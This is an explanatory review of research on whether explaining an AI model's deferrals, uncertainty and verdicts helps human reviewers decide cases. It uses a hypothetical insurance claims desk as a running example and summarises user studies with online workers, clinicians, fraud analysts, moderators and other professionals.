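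Suppose a can be anything from 0 to 2 and b anything from 1.2 to 2.8. The method compares the lowest and highest possible scores for each set of fixed inputs:

| What stays fixed | Lowest score | Highest score | Deferral guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.8 | 2.8 | No |
| b = 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| a = 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

The explanation is therefore "a = 1". With a jump in water use of that size, the model would defer no matter what the plumber reported. For models with many inputs, MINABRO uses integer programming, a standard way to solve problems made up of yes-or-no choices, to find the smallest set.

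The guarantee covers every combination of the remaining inputs within their stated ranges, including combinations that no real claim would have. It depends on those ranges. If b could fall to 0, the score could be 2 even with a fixed, and the explanation would have to include both inputs. The guarantee also covers only what the model would do, not whether deferring was sensible or what information would settle the claim.

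Even the smallest set of inputs that explains a deferral can be too large to help. In tests on ten datasets, explanations of deferrals included an average of two of the 30 inputs for a breast cancer dataset, but all eight for a diabetes dataset. For one handwritten digit that could have been a 3 or an 8, the explanation included 417 of 784 pixels, compared with 495 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. Explanations of deferrals were usually longer than explanations of decisions, probably because the score has to stay between two limits rather than on one side of a single limit. Fernandes and Rocha measured how long the explanations were and how quickly they were produced, but did not measure whether they helped anyone decide.

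### Dividing the doubt among the inputs

Other methods explain the amount of uncertainty instead of the deferral. CLUE, introduced in *Getting a CLUE* (2020), shows which inputs could change to make a model more certain. It uses a second model, trained to generate realistic cases, to keep the altered case plausible.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, give each input a share of the doubt. Their system compresses a case into a short summary, as many neural networks do before making a prediction, and then tries to rebuild the original inputs from it. If x is the original value of an input, x̂ the rebuilt value and ω the input's share of the total importance for the prediction, its contribution to the uncertainty is

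|x − x̂| · ω

If the system rebuilds an input with an error of 0.5, and that input carries 40% of the importance, the input adds 0.20 to the total uncertainty. The total is the sum over all inputs.

In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The total uncertainty was 0.916, and the entry "Smoker: yes" accounted for 0.48 of it. An oncologist who saw this said a yes or no wasn't enough and doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. An insurance reviewer could react the same way to a file that recorded only "corrosion: yes".

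But it was the oncologist who worked out that information was missing. The method measures how badly the system rebuilds an input, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign that a case differs from the training data. The system might easily rebuild a familiar type of claim with evenly balanced evidence, so this method could miss the reason for the doubt.

### What happened when people saw the cause

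Few of these methods have been tested with people. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether or how their model-agnostic explanations are useful to humans, and leave a user study to future work. Their follow-up, *I do not know! but why?* (2023), adds semifactuals and similar examples and evaluates the methods on six datasets. In the user study in *Getting a CLUE*, people were better at predicting a model's behaviour after seeing its explanations, but this is a different skill from deciding the case.

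Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts to assess nine predictions about blood cells. The experts saw each prediction with an uncertainty score, said how much they agreed, and then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. With the score alone, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty.

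That looks promising for deferred cases, which have high uncertainty too. However, every high-uncertainty prediction in the study was wrong, so any explanation that made people more doubtful would have looked like a success. At the insurance desk, 60% of the model's verdicts on deferred claims are right, and extra doubt about all of them could make reviewers reject good advice. The study also measured changes in confidence, not in decisions.

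The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues was larger and did measure decisions. One of its two kinds of written explanation gave reasons for the AI system's certainty score, using a method from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). The method finds passages that agree or conflict with one another, then uses a language model to describe how they affected the score.

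| What people saw with the verdict | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | Helpfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |
| Score and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Score and reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |

Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the score alone, but neither had a significant effect on how often they used the AI's prediction instead of doing more research. Having the source documents on the same screen may have made the explanations less important. Participants also saw the AI's prediction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect giving only the cause of doubt would have.

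One explanation from the experiment shows how stating the cause of the AI's doubt could help reviewers. The claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was only 31% certain that this was false, partly because a source contained the words "never generate". But the source had quoted those words to deny that a professor had said them. A careful reader could see that this part of the doubt came from a misreading and dismiss it. Other readers may not have followed the explanation, and one participant described some of the explanations as contradictory and confused.

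### When the stated cause points to the wrong place

A reviewer who is told that the model was unsure about the meter readings may check them carefully and skim the rest of the file. If the real problem is in the invoice, the reviewer might have done better with no explanation.

Artelt and colleagues tested whether their explanations showed the true cause of a rejection. They added random noise to 30% of the inputs, picked out the cases that the model rejected because of the noise, and checked what share of the noisy inputs each explanation included. The counterfactuals included between 4% and 50% on average, depending on the model and dataset. The lists of important inputs did better, at 18% to 58%.

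These figures show that the explanations were incomplete, but not necessarily wrong. When four inputs are noisy, a correct counterfactual that includes only one input identifies just a quarter of them. The test didn't count how often the explanations identified inputs without noise as noisy, which would be a better measure of how misleading the explanations were.

A correct counterfactual can also mislead a reviewer. In the worked example, it points to water use because the score is twice as sensitive to a as to b. But a meter is usually reliable, whereas a plumber's impression of wear may be a guess. The input that would most easily change the model's decision isn't necessarily the one most likely to be wrong. *δ-CLUE* (2021) addresses the related problem that many different changes can reduce the same uncertainty, by producing a varied set of them. A reviewer who saw both "a = 1.25" and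 "b = 1.0" would be less likely to overlook the invoice.

There is some evidence that pointing to the doubtful part of an answer makes people check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words.

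| | No uncertainty shown | Score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source link | 56% | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | 25% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 65% |

People who saw a score for each step checked less than the other group and were no more accurate. Both groups agreed with about 52% of the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. This would be a problem for claims with missing information, because the reviewer has to look outside the file to find it. But the scores showed only where the model was unsure. A message that explains why, such as "the invoice has no date", might lead the reviewer to check more, for example by making a phone call.

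The risk of misdirecting reviewers also depends on the cause. The desk's software can record which rule sent a claim to a person and check whether a required document is in the file, so it can report these causes without interpreting the model. It can only estimate whether a claim lies between two answers or is unlike the training data. To test these estimates before showing them to reviewers, the desk could alter one document in each of several copies of old claims and keep the copies that the model now defers. It could then count how often the stated cause names the altered document and how often it names a different one.

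## Whether explanations help reviewers catch the model's errors

On 42 of the 150 deferred claims at the insurance desk, the model is wrong but the reviewer alone would be right. Any display that reveals the model's verdict could lead the reviewer to get some of these wrong. Supporters of explanations expect them to lower this risk because a reviewer who sees why the model favours paying can see where it went wrong. Critics reply that reasons make any verdict more convincing, including a wrong one.

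If explanations help people check a verdict, reviewers should accept fewer wrong verdicts and about as many right ones. If explanations mainly persuade, reviewers should accept more of both. Overall accuracy may look the same either way. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable. Sun judges an explanation's utility by whether it helps people reach their goal, so a plausible explanation can still have no utility.

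### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran the best-known test of this question in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that nobody could do well by only copying the AI. Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions.

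One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote an argument of up to two sentences. Another version explained the two most likely answers instead of one. About 100 people took part in each condition.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but the explanations didn't contribute to the improvement. The same was true on the other two tasks. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights chosen by a researcher did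 no better than automatic ones, so poor explanations don't seem to be why explaining the answer didn't help.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and participants were told the right answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

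The researchers also tried a display designed for cases on which the AI was unsure. It explained only the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was above the median, and both possible answers when it was below. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 high-confidence reviews but only 18 of the 25 low-confidence ones. People followed the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews when they saw explanations for both answers, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

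Reviewers' preferences would be a poor guide to choosing a display. On beer reviews, 70% of workers found the AI's help useful when the display included a researcher's highlights, compared with 57% when it showed only the AI's answer and confidence.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a medical trial, explanations were just as ineffective at helping clinicians catch a model's systematic errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from an ordinary model, and others saw predictions from one the researchers had biased against certain groups of patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

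| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The trial also doesn't show that the heatmaps made wrong predictions more convincing, since clinicians who saw them did slightly better with both models. Its results are compatible with anything from a small harm to a gain of about 7 points.

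### More persuasive reasons

Language models can write explanations that are much more fluent than a heatmap or a list of highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this fluency helps. The 320 participants used a table of facts, such as age, education and study time, to predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o were right between 67% and 76% of the time. One group saw only these predictions, while other groups also saw reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

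Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but they slowed people's decisions.

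These results seem to contradict those of Cohen and colleagues, whose students did much better on law-school questions when they saw an AI's reasons. The AI's accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference, since theirs was right 60% of the time. A better explanation is that their students could check the reasons more easily. A logic question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, but a participant who reads that a university degree suggests a high income can't tell from the table whether that holds for the person described.

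Ease of checking can't fully explain the different results, however, because Bansal and colleagues also used law-school questions and found no benefit. Their explanations covered one or two answers, whereas the AI's explanations in the later study covered every option. Bansal and colleagues also took care to match the arguments for wrong and right answers in tone and length, which may have made them harder to tell apart. With only 20 students in each group, the later study may also have overstated the benefit.

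### Plausible explanations also mislead models

A desk that has a second model check the first model's verdicts may not avoid these problems. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can read both text and images. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about a picture was right. The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation.

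| What the models saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer and a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer and a chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Answer and a deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Benk and Miller found a similar shift in people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations. Explanations written to persuade the models had no more effect than plain justifications. The content did matter, because generic text with no information about the picture made the models slightly less willing to accept an answer.

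If a second model at the desk behaved like the average of these 14, adding a plain justification would make it miss about eight more of the 60 wrong verdicts and wrongly reject about ten fewer of the 90 right ones. Its total errors would fall slightly, even though it caught fewer of the wrong verdicts. The desk should therefore count accepted wrong verdicts separately from rejected right ones.

The effect varied between models. Explanations didn't reduce the rejection of wrong answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Luna on the main set of questions, but they did for Luna on a separate set.

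### What the pooled studies found

Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which pooled the results of many experiments and found that explanations based on rules or input features often don't improve decisions any more than showing the AI's prediction alone.

A broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to the result.

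It also found that people and AI together tended to beat either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This is more encouraging for deferral, because the desk's reviewers are more accurate than its model on deferred claims. But the average covers many tasks and ways of working together, and a desk could still choose a display that makes its reviewers perform worse.

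Pooling can also hide differences between explanations. If some help people check an answer and others only make it more convincing, the average effect could be close to zero even though both kinds have an effect.

### Checking has to be cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked with Bansal, offer a reason for the mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. In their example, solving a large maze takes a long time, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the good routes and spend time only on the mazes the AI got wrong.

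If checking were perfect, accuracy would be

a + (1 − a) · h

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right and h is the person's accuracy on the rest. Even an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. At the desk, with independent errors, the result would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, or 132 correct decisions in 150. That is 27 more than reviewers reach alone.

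Most explanations can't be checked like this. A list of influential words shows what the model relied on, but not whether its conclusion is true. A model can also reach a wrong verdict for a sensible reason, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the reason learns little. Some checks work in only one direction. For example, a route through a maze is wrong if it crosses a wall, but the maze may have another way out.

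Fok and Weld also suggest why explanations might need to cover every option. To tell which of three exits is closest, for example, a person needs to compare the shortest routes to all three, because a route to one doesn't show whether another is closer. This is a conjecture, but it fits the success of the AI explanations that covered every answer to the law-school questions.

To support their argument, they sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's answer and confidence had been enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. The pattern is suggestive, but they knew the results when they sorted them, and an explanation that worked may look easier to check in hindsight.

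Explanations that are easy to check are probably less common among deferred cases. If the model found a document that settled the kitchen floor claim, it would usually be confident enough to decide the claim itself. The claims left for reviewers are more likely to depend on something the file doesn't prove, such as when the joint began to drip. Some explanations can still be checked, though, since quotations improved accuracy on the deferred sentences that Jain and colleagues studied.

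### When people bother to check

People also have to make the effort to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four possible exits was the right way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed a route, which passed through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

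| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Highlighted routes reduced acceptance of wrong answers in large mazes but not in small or medium ones |
| Form of the explanation | People accepted more wrong answers when the route was a list such as "left, up, right" than when it was highlighted on the maze |
| Visibility of the mistake | Nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
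| Payment for a right answer | People accepted fewer wrong answers for 50 cents than for 1 cent |
| Money people would trade for an explanation | People valued explanations more in harder mazes and when the explanations were easier to understand |

The highlighted route saved people little effort in small mazes, where the exit was easy to find. It saved them a lot in large mazes, and they caught more mistakes there. Written directions gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and people who saw them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation.

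The reasoning can be written as a rule. Checking is worthwhile if

w · s · B > C

where w is the chance that the verdict is wrong, s is the chance that checking will lead the reviewer to correct a wrong verdict, B is the benefit of correcting it, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose a wrong decision on the kitchen floor costs the insurer $4,800 and a phone call to the plumber would correct half of the model's mistakes. With a 40% chance of error, the call is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × $4,800 = $960, far more than it costs.

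For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same call would be worth only $240. Reviewers therefore have a stronger reason to check deferred claims than ordinary advice, provided they know how often the model is wrong on deferred claims. But the $960 goes to the insurer, not to the reviewer who makes the call. If reviewers get credit only for the number of claims they finish, they may not check even a very clear explanation.

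The maze studies show that explanations can help people catch errors, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which seldom happens with real models. Before the main test, participants also practised with the AI and learned which of their answers were right.

### How much an ideal reviewer could gain

Before testing a display on people, a desk can estimate the most it could possibly help. Guo and colleagues do this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of whatever information is available. If D is the reviewer's own decision, V is the display, and R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, the value the display adds is

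R(D and V) − R(D)

Suppose each correct decision scores 1. The desk's reviewers are right 70% of the time, so R(D) is 0.70. If their errors are independent of the model's and they are equally reliable on every claim, they should keep their own answers whatever the model's verdict, so showing them the verdict alone adds nothing. A display that always revealed whether the reviewer or the model was right would raise the score to 0.88, so helping reviewers choose between the two answers can add at most 0.18.

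To estimate the value from past claims, the desk would need the reviewers' unaided decisions, what the display would have shown, and the true outcomes. It would then:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome from the reviewer's decision alone.
2. Train another to predict it from the decision and the display.
3. Use each model's predictions to choose the best decision on claims that neither has seen.
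4. Subtract the first model's average score from the second's.

An explanation computed entirely from the claim file contains no new facts about the claim, but it can still have value by this measure because reviewers don't use everything in the file. *Explanations are a Means to an End* defines a companion measure as the gap between the best score possible with the whole file and the best score possible with the reviewer's decision and the explanation. A large gap means the explanation leaves out much that could still help.

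A high value shows only that the display contains useful information, not that people will use it. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more over their unaided decisions when the AI's predictions contained more information that their own judgements lacked. They also built a version of SHAP, the method that scores each input's contribution, to show which inputs supply this extra information. Showing this version alongside ordinary SHAP reduced errors more than showing ordinary SHAP alone.

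*ComplLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to written material by training a language model to point out useful signals that people haven't used. For the kitchen floor, such a model might mention the corroded joint if reviewers usually overlook corrosion, but leave out the meter readings if reviewers always check those. To train it, the desk would need records of what its reviewers decide without help.

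### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

One way to get those records is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's. This may also stop them from anchoring on it. Asking first is an example of what researchers call a *cognitive forcing function*, a measure that makes people think before they accept advice. Another example is making people wait before they can see the AI's explanation.

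Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures in *To Trust or to Think*. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, people followed fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Making people think harder may therefore make them more sceptical in general, which helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right.

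In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 participants to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants in the groups that received advice gave their own estimate first and could then revise it. One of these groups always saw an algorithm's estimate, while another saw it only when a trained policy predicted that it would be more accurate than the participant's own.

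The score below is 1 minus the squared error, so estimating a 30% chance that someone would break the terms scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if they kept to them. Influence measures how far people moved towards the algorithm's estimate when they saw it.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | none |
| Always, after their own | 0.770 | 0.32 |
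| When the policy predicted it would help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

People gave each piece of advice much more weight when they saw advice less often. The policy showed it in only 37% of cases and still scored slightly better than constant advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so there was little reason to involve people to improve accuracy. When the researchers converted the estimates into yes-or-no predictions, people under the policy missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% under constant advice, a drawback that the average score does not show.

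Answering first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people gave an estimate and then saw the algorithm's. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's answer worse in about a third of those cases.

A similar step helped the model judges. Cai and colleagues told ten of them to answer the question themselves before assessing the proposed answer. The models rejected an average of 13% more wrong answers than they did with persuasive explanations and no such instruction. Telling them instead to judge conservatively produced an average increase of 25%, but slightly lowered the rejection rate for one model.

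### Choosing the display case by case

If different reviewers need different help, the desk could choose a display for each claim. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a system that learns these choices while a person works. For each new case, it estimates the person's chance of error with each kind of support and usually picks the kind with the lowest estimate. It sometimes tries another kind to learn how well that works.

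One version bases the estimates on the most similar cases the person has already decided. If one of the desk's reviewers made two mistakes on ten similar pipe claims with evidence and four on ten with a rationale, the system would normally show evidence on that reviewer's next pipe claim.

The researchers tested the system on 80 people. In an image task, people could receive no help, a model's prediction, or a summary of other people's answers. They made significantly fewer errors when the system chose among these options than when they always received the same one. But each group had only five people, and the researchers had distorted certain images so that each kind of support would fail on some of them. On questions about subjects such as biology and mathematics, the system did only as well as always showing a language model's answer, because that answer helped most people on most subjects.

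*Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) applied the idea to explanations. Players competed at Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues get easier and players try to answer before their opponents. Everyone saw the AI's current guess. For each question, a program chose from 20 combinations of displays, including alternative answers with the AI's confidence in each, similar past questions, highlighted words, and a signal about whether to answer now.

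Among 20 expert players, those with selected explanations scored higher than those who saw every explanation, and higher than the AI playing alone. Among 20 online workers, those with selected explanations scored only slightly higher than those who saw them all, and about as high as the AI. With so few players in each condition, differences in skill could explain some of the advantage.

Both systems need feedback to learn. The Quizbowl program took about 60 questions to settle on which displays to choose, and players' results were available immediately. A claims desk may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. If it used reviewers' agreement with the model as feedback instead, the system would learn to choose the most persuasive display. It should train on old claims with known outcomes, or wait for the outcomes of new ones.

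### An experiment that would decide the matter

The clearest test would keep the verdict and the reasons the same and change only how easy the reasons are to check. The desk could take old deferred claims whose outcomes it now knows and assign each one at random to one of three displays:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with a written rationale
- the verdict with the same rationale, in which every factual statement links to the passage that supports or contradicts it

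Reviewers would give their own answer before seeing the display, so the desk could see which decisions changed. It would also record how often they opened the linked passages. Comparing the linked rationale with the verdict alone could produce these results:

| Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts accepted | Likely effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | About as many | It helps reviewers check |
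| More | More | It persuades them |
| Fewer | Fewer | It makes them more sceptical |

If reviewers caught more errors with the linked rationale than with the plain one, that would support Fok and Weld's account. If they opened the links mainly when checking was quick or the claim was large, that would support Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. If both rationales made reviewers more likely to accept wrong verdicts, and by the same amount, making reasons easier to check would not have solved the problem.

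The test would have to be large. If reviewers accept 50% of wrong verdicts when they see the verdict alone, and the linked rationale lowers this to 40%, the desk would need about 385 wrong verdicts per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Since 40% of the model's verdicts on deferred claims are wrong, each display would need about 960 deferred claims, and all three would need nearly 2,900. At 150 deferrals per 1,000 claims, the desk would have to draw these from about 19,000 past claims. It would need more if each reviewer's decisions tend to be alike.

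## Whether the findings hold for people who review cases for a living

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students who judged unfamiliar cases for a short time. An insurance reviewer may have seen hundreds of pipe claims, gets a new queue of cases every morning, and can phone the plumber. The reviewer may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and has to justify it if the policyholder complains.

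These differences could make displays either more or less useful. Experienced reviewers may have less to gain from them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, evidence no longer helped practised fact-checkers. But experts can still misread a screen. Clinicians who saw a deferral notice still missed treatments that patients needed.

Direct evidence is scarce. According to reviews cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), only about 5% of evaluations of AI explanations test professionals on their own work.

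### Fraud analysts and the purchases a model deferred

The closest match to the insurance desk is a fraud team that works for a large online shop. A model approves about 82% of purchases and rejects about 3%, and analysts review those with scores in between. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three of these analysts on 1,300 deferred purchases.

The analysts worked first from the purchase details alone, then with the model's risk score, and finally with the score and an explanation showing the six inputs that had influenced it most. They were right 62.0% of the time with the details alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost with the score, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

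*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) retested the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Half of the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those analysts normally review. The second experiment used the normal 15% and let analysts pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

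It also included two sham explanations. One listed inputs chosen at random, and the other listed useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts reviewed 500 purchases with each display.

| What analysts saw | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 79 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
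| With SHAP explanation | 67 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 66 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| With LIME explanation | 58 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 56 | 82.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% |
| With useless inputs | 62 | 81.2% | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate. None of the three real explanations further improved the analysts' decisions, and together they slowed the analysts down. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

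Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display. The researchers therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions:

(0.8 × value of good purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all good purchases)

The 4 stands for the sale plus expected future business worth three times as much. Blocking a good purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because the shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. An approved fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked sale of the same size. If all purchases were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue, so by this measure the analysts were useful.

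The score had a small and statistically insignificant effect on revenue. It led analysts to block fewer good purchases, but they caught only about half of the frauds with or without it. An insurer could similarly make the mistake of choosing a display that improves accuracy mainly by reducing the cheaper kind of error.

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each purchase passed to a senior analyst, and about 22 of the 28 seconds saved by the score came from fewer referrals rather than faster reading. Some of the rest may have come from practice, since the analysts always worked without the score first. Practice can't explain why they were slower with explanations, because they saw those last.

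The first experiment's large share of fraud may explain why the two studies disagree about the score, though with only three analysts, one person's habits could also have had a large effect on either result. Analysts who expect one fraud in seven will approve many bad purchases when half are fraudulent, so a desk that tests displays on old claims should keep the usual mix of valid and invalid ones.

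### Moderators who saved a second per post

Explanations did save time in a study of content moderators at Snapchat. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 experienced moderators to judge 2,400 posts each, 800 with each of three displays. One showed only the post, and another added the general rule the post supposedly broke. The third highlighted the relevant words in the post and labelled their role, such as the group under attack or a dehumanising comparison.

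Moderators took about 18 seconds per post without an explanation. The general rule made no difference to their speed, but the labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

Moderators who know the policy by heart have little reason to read it again. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the general rule only when in doubt, and another 12% said they had ignored it. But 60% said they had consistently used the labelled highlights, which showed them which words to read first.

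Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with the highlights and three were slower, though all three had seen the highlights first and may still have been getting used to the task.

The explanations were also better than a real system could have provided. The researchers took them from a dataset labelled by people and edited some by hand, because the best model then available did much worse. They deliberately made 10% of the explanations wrong, but those posts did break the rules, so a moderator who trusted the explanation would still have made the right decision. Only a further 10% of posts, which broke no rule, could show whether explanations led moderators to remove harmless posts. Moderators were no less accurate with explanations on those posts either.

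### Optometrists who liked the explanations

Professionals may prefer explanations that don't improve their decisions. In Gomez, Wang and colleagues' *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), 87 optometrists decided whether patients needed to see a glaucoma specialist within three months, within a year, or not yet. Each judged five patients without AI and five with each of three AI displays. The AI was right about four out of every five patients.

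One display showed only the AI's recommendation. Another added the three test results that had influenced the recommendation most. The third was a scorecard that started at 470 points and subtracted points for each risk factor. One patient ended with 342, below the cut-off of 395 for an urgent referral.

| What optometrists saw | Accuracy | Median seconds | Agreed with a wrong recommendation | Liked best by |
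|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | 51% | 35 | | 13% |
| Data and recommendation | 58% | 28 | 77% | 2% |
| With three main test results | 60% | 33 | 92% | 31% |
| With scorecard | 62% | 33 | 85% | 54% |

All three displays improved accuracy compared with no AI, but the differences between them weren't significant. Participants were fastest with the bare recommendation, but almost none of them liked it best.

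Optometrists agreed with wrong advice significantly more often when they saw the three main test results than when they saw no explanation. Gomez and colleagues advise caution about this result because each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per display. The averages also imply that optometrists almost never reached the right answer when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. If the AI had been right for only 60% of patients, as the desk's model is on deferred claims, the optometrists' accuracy would have been about 45% to 47% with any of the three displays.

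### Sleep scorers and a confounded gain

The most favourable result for explanations among professionals comes from sleep medicine. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. The AI suggested where arousals began, and sometimes also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had influenced it. Scorers received this help either from the start or only after they had scored the recording themselves.

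When scorers used the AI to check their own work, those who saw its explanations did about 30% better than those who saw only its suggestions. Using the AI afterwards and reading explanations both took extra time, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start.

The size of the gain is doubtful because each condition used a different patient's recording. The researchers tried to choose recordings on which the AI did about equally well, but it found 95% of the arousals in the recording that scorers checked with explanations and 85% in the one they checked without them. Better suggestions from the AI could account for some of the improvement.

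The measure also favours the AI. The researchers compared the scorers' marks with those of the clinic whose recordings had trained the model. A scorer who adopted the model's habits would therefore match the clinic's marks more closely, even where other experts would disagree with them.

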